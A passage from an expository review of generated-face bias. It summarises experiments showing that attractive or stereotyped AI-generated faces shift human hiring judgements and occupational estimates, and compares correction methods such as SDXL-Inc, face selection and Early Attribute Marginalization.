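Models are better suited to searching for possible associations, because they can make thousands of choices that would exhaust a human panel. People can then rate edited faces to test the most interesting results. The auditor should first confirm that the model uses the picture. Alvero and colleagues considered having models judge job candidates from written profiles with photographs, but dropped the idea after a small pilot. The models could describe the images when asked, but didn't consistently use them in their hiring judgements.

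An auditor needs human raters to find out how opinions differ, such as whether Indian and American raters trust the same faces, or whether half of a panel rates women higher while the other half doesn't.

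## What follows from an audit, and what can be corrected?

An audit may show that a generator's faces are more attractive than photographs of real people, or that most of the accountants it generates are men. These findings matter more if the pictures change how viewers judge real people, and several experiments have tested whether they do. Researchers have also tried to correct generated faces at nearly every stage of the pipeline, though they usually check only how many people of each group appear.

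### Real candidates among attractive generated ones

Alvero and colleagues followed their audit with a hiring experiment whose main analyses they preregistered. They asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a job as a Customer Success Associate. Everyone first rated the same four candidates, which showed how strict each person was, and then rated 20 more. Twelve of the 20 were test candidates, identical for all participants, with photographs of real people. The other eight had the same written qualifications for everyone, but their pictures differed between groups of participants.

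One group saw eight unmodified photographs. Another saw the same photographs with smoother and brighter skin, an edit modelled on a feature of the app Facetune. A third group saw eight generated faces, chosen because earlier raters found them highly attractive. Those faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for the unmodified photographs. The table shows how each group rated the twelve test candidates.

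| | Unmodified photographs | Retouched photographs | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability (1–7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| Advanced to an interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |

After adjustment for strictness, seeing the generated faces lowered the test candidates' hireability ratings by 0.15 points and their trustworthiness ratings by 0.17. About five fewer candidates in every hundred advanced to an interview. Seeing the retouched photographs had no detectable effect.

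The evidence is strongest for trustworthiness. Alvero and colleagues used one-sided tests because they had predicted lower ratings. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. With two-sided tests and the same correction, only the difference in trustworthiness would be significant (p = 0.02, against 0.07 for the other two).

It's less clear what caused the drop. Participants rated candidates with generated faces slightly more hireable and trustworthy than those with unmodified photographs, so they didn't simply dislike the profiles with generated faces. Attractiveness is an obvious possible cause, but the generated faces also looked more polished and had a different ethnic mix. The retouching was too mild to establish whether attractiveness was responsible. Showing another group real photographs rated 5.75 for attractiveness would show whether attractive real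 people have the same effect.

Ordinary generated pictures would probably have a smaller effect, since even the highest-rated system in the audit averaged only 5.16. The experiment also covered one job and one session, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

### Six pictures of an accountant

Generated pictures can also change people's ideas about who does a job. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered studies that used pictures from versions of Stable Diffusion XL. Participants looked at six faces, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage.

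| Estimate | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| White people among US chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six White people | One person of each of six races |
| Men among US accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men and three women |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with varying facial hair |
| Middle Eastern women with head coverings | Six covered women | Three covered and three uncovered women |

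For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. Compared with this baseline, seeing the mixed sets lowered estimates in all four studies. Seeing the uniform sets raised estimates in three studies and had no significant effect in the other, which asked about the share of White people.

The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and told others that an artist had made them. The label made no significant difference, so telling viewers that a picture is generated may do little to stop it from influencing them.

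AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. A participant who took one White face in six as representative would estimate that about 17% of American journalists are White, which is far too low. Participants also gave their estimates right after studying the faces, and may have guessed that the pictures were meant as a clue.

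In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants repeatedly saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, they saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. White men made up 85% of those pictures.

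Participants picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The control group accounts for practice at the task, but real photographs of mostly White male managers might have had the same effect.

All these experiments changed who appeared in the pictures or how the people looked overall. None showed equal numbers of women and men while varying only how often each group smiled. It is therefore untested whether an association such as the one between gender and smiling changes what viewers believe about women and men.

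### Correcting the training data or the sampling

A developer can start by changing the training photographs. Generators trained on different racial mixes reproduced those mixes, and retraining StyleGAN2 on faces with neutral expressions removed most of its smiles. AlDahoul and colleagues used FFHQ photographs to make Stable Diffusion XL's faces more varied within each race. The average similarity between faces of Middle Eastern people fell from 0.61 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 means identical.

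Training a text-to-image system on equal numbers of women and men may not be enough to balance its output. In a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, AlDahoul and colleagues found equal numbers of women and men, yet 65% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of "a person" showed men. They conclude that the training data can't fully explain the bias. But their sample combined images with captions containing "woman", "man", "child", "face" or "person". If most of the pictures captioned "person" showed men, the model could have learned that link from a collection that was balanced overall. Counting the women and men in those pictures separately would test this.

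Changing how latent points are sampled requires no retraining. With StyleGAN, weaker truncation brings back faces from smaller groups, but it can't make them more common than they are without truncation.

### Keeping 500 faces out of 50,000

A third option is to leave the generator alone and choose among its outputs. *Capturing variability in children's faces* (Thierry, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to make a set of children's faces for psychology experiments. The team generated 50,000 StyleGAN2 faces at ψ = 0.75. One researcher looked through them for children, discarding faces with distorted features, until she had 80 to 100 faces in each of five perceived groups: Black, East Asian, Hispanic or Latino, South Asian and White.

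The researchers then had 585 American adults check the resulting 500 faces. At least 25 of them estimated the age, gender, ethnicity and emotion of the child in each face. For 195 faces, the most common answer on ethnicity was "White", about twice as many as the researchers had intended.

Some of the excess could come from mistakes that are hard to avoid when searching for a rare group. Suppose raters would call 40 of 2,000 faces South Asian and 1,500 White. A researcher who finds all 40 but also mistakes 2% of the White faces for South Asian ones would select 70 faces, including 30 that raters would call White.

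The answer choices may also have contributed. Raters had 15 ethnic categories instead of five, and on average they agreed on only 47% of their answers. If 40% of raters call a child White, 35% Chinese and 25% Filipino, the most common answer is "White", even though most raters saw an Asian child. It's therefore better to report the full distribution of answers for a face than only the most common one, as Thierry and colleagues recommend.

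They also made a smaller set of 392 faces with a better ethnic balance by removing many that looked White. Neither selection aimed to balance expressions, and raters saw 315 of the original 500 children as happy. The ratings are public, so an auditor could calculate D for smiling among girls and boys.

### Twelve versions of one generator

AlDahoul and colleagues also modified Stable Diffusion XL itself. They used it to make pictures of 21 professions for each combination of six races and two genders, such as Asian women, then fine-tuned a separate version of the model on each of the twelve sets. The training captions named only the profession, so the version trained on pictures of Asian women learned to produce an Asian woman when prompted for "a doctor". The combined system, SDXL-Inc, picks one of the twelve versions at random for each picture. Users can change the mix by adjusting how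 often it picks each version.

The researchers tested the system on eight professions and eight other words, such as "intelligent" and "poor". The standard deviation of the gender shares fell from 40.3 to 2.7 percentage points. For doctors, the share of women rose from 5% to 50%. None of the eight other words appeared in the fine-tuning, so the correction also works beyond the professions used in training.

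The racial shares were less even. The researchers' own classifier labeled 27.7% of SDXL-Inc's doctors as Middle Eastern and 5.7% as Latino, although each group should have made up 16.7%. Together they account for 33.3%, the intended total. Either the Latino version generated many people who looked Middle Eastern, or the classifier confused the two groups.

Rewriting the prompt gave similar results without fine-tuning. GPT-4 checks whether a prompt specifies a race and gender, and adds random ones if it doesn't. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes a related method that repeatedly adjusts the prompt until a series of images matches a chosen mix. This method relies on a classifier or on the generator's description of its images, both of which may be unreliable, according to the paper.

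Corrections can also make the pictures worse. *FairImagen* (2025), which tests a method that needs no retraining, reports that the settings with the best fairness scores for gender or race tended to lower image quality and accuracy. When the method corrected gender and race together, one fairness score sometimes improved while the other got worse.

### Half the faces are women, and the gap remains

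Suppose a generator draws 20 women and 80 men, and 70% of the women and 40% of the men smile. A correction such as SDXL-Inc could change the mix to 50 women and 50 men without changing how either group looks.

| | Women | Men | Smiling women | Smiling men | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original faces | 20 | 80 | 14 | 32 | 0.30 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Equal shares and equal smiling | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

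Half the faces are now women, but D is still 0.30, so raters who prefer smiling faces will still tend to rate the women higher. Counting only the women and men would not reveal this remaining problem.

The last row shows how selection could remove the association. The auditor keeps 10 of the 35 smiling women and all 15 women who aren't smiling, along with 10 smiling men and 15 men who aren't smiling. This reduces D to zero but discards half the faces.

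The number of faces needed grows quickly with the number of attributes to balance. Gender, smiling, glasses, formal clothes and age (young or old) have 32 combinations. Spreading 500 faces evenly across them leaves fewer than 16 for each, and some combinations may be so rare that the auditor has to generate many thousands of faces to find enough. An auditor can instead balance only the attributes that matter for the study and report the remaining gaps.

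SDXL-Inc could easily leave such gaps in place. Its twelve versions were trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, so if women smile more than men in the original model's pictures, they probably will in the new versions' pictures too. AlDahoul and colleagues measured the share of each race and gender, but not smiles, clothes or perceived traits.

### When the prompt already names the gender

When a user asks for a woman in a particular job, perhaps for a recruitment poster, the system usually draws one, so there are no group shares to correct. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested how pictures of men and women still differ. The researchers prompted four text-to-image systems for a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations, using the same starting noise for both. A vision-language model, instead of human raters, described the pictures.

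Men were more often shown at work, while women more often posed or smiled. Women also looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of system and occupation. The gap in posture was absent from portraits generated without naming a job, so it wasn't just the way these systems draw women.

The researchers then compared several corrections. Diffusion models settle most of a picture's layout in the first 10–20% of their steps. The new method, Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), therefore makes two predictions at each early step, one for a man and one for a woman, and follows their average:

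early prediction = ½ × (prediction for "man") + ½ × (prediction for "woman")

After that, it follows only the user's prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, it averages for the first 10 of the 28 steps. The table shows how much of the job-related gap in posture, gaze, activity and objects remained across the four systems, and how often the picture showed the requested gender.

| Correction | Gap remaining | Requested gender shown |
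|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 82–86% | 97–100% |
| Start with "person" | 61–69% | 89–91% |
| Start with one fixed gender | 55–63% | 76–82% |
| Guide the image with chosen concepts (Fair Diffusion) | 71–129% | 95–99% |
| Average both genders early (EAM) | 28–42% | 95–100% |

Fair Diffusion widened the gap on two systems because it reversed some differences, for example by making the man pose while the woman worked. On one of them, the method looked almost perfect under a summary score that let opposite differences cancel out. Averaging D values can hide gaps in the same way. If a correction changes D for smiling from 0.3 to −0.3 and D for glasses from −0.3 to 0.3, the average is zero both before and after, although neither gap has shrunk. An auditor should therefore report each D separately.

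EAM works much less well on the features that face audits usually measure. The gap in expression, clothing and jewellery shrank by only 13–28%, and the age gap by 29–40%. Chakraborty and colleagues say this is because these details form in later steps, after the averaging has stopped. Removing these gaps would require another correction late in the process.

### Using generated faces in research

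Correcting every association is rarely practical, so researchers who use generated faces need to limit what they conclude from them. Harrison and colleagues warn against treating impressions as facts, and they extend this warning to machine learning. They say nobody should use faces from their slider method to train or tune a model unless it is clear that the model is for studying stereotypes. Otherwise, faces that people steered towards "trustworthy" could become training data for software that supposedly detects trustworthy people.

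They also ask researchers to analyse and report the biases of both the generator and the participants, and to avoid them where possible. For a StyleGAN study, that would mean publishing the truncation setting, how the faces were selected, and the D values for the random faces. Harrison and colleagues didn't collect detailed information on their participants' race or ethnicity, for privacy reasons, but they say future studies of facial stereotypes should take it into account.

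The follow-up experiments that Harrison and colleagues recommend shouldn't depend on the generator. A second generator trained on the same photographs isn't a good choice, because it may have learned the same associations. Photographs of real people are better, if they don't come from the original generator's training set.

Thierry and colleagues similarly warn against using their set of generated children's faces to compare perceived racial groups until someone has tested how the faces compare with those of real children. People judge StyleGAN2's White adult faces to be real more often than its other adult faces, so a difference in ratings between White and Black children's faces could come from how realistic the pictures look. Having people rate both the generated faces and photographs of real children would show whether the same difference appears in each.
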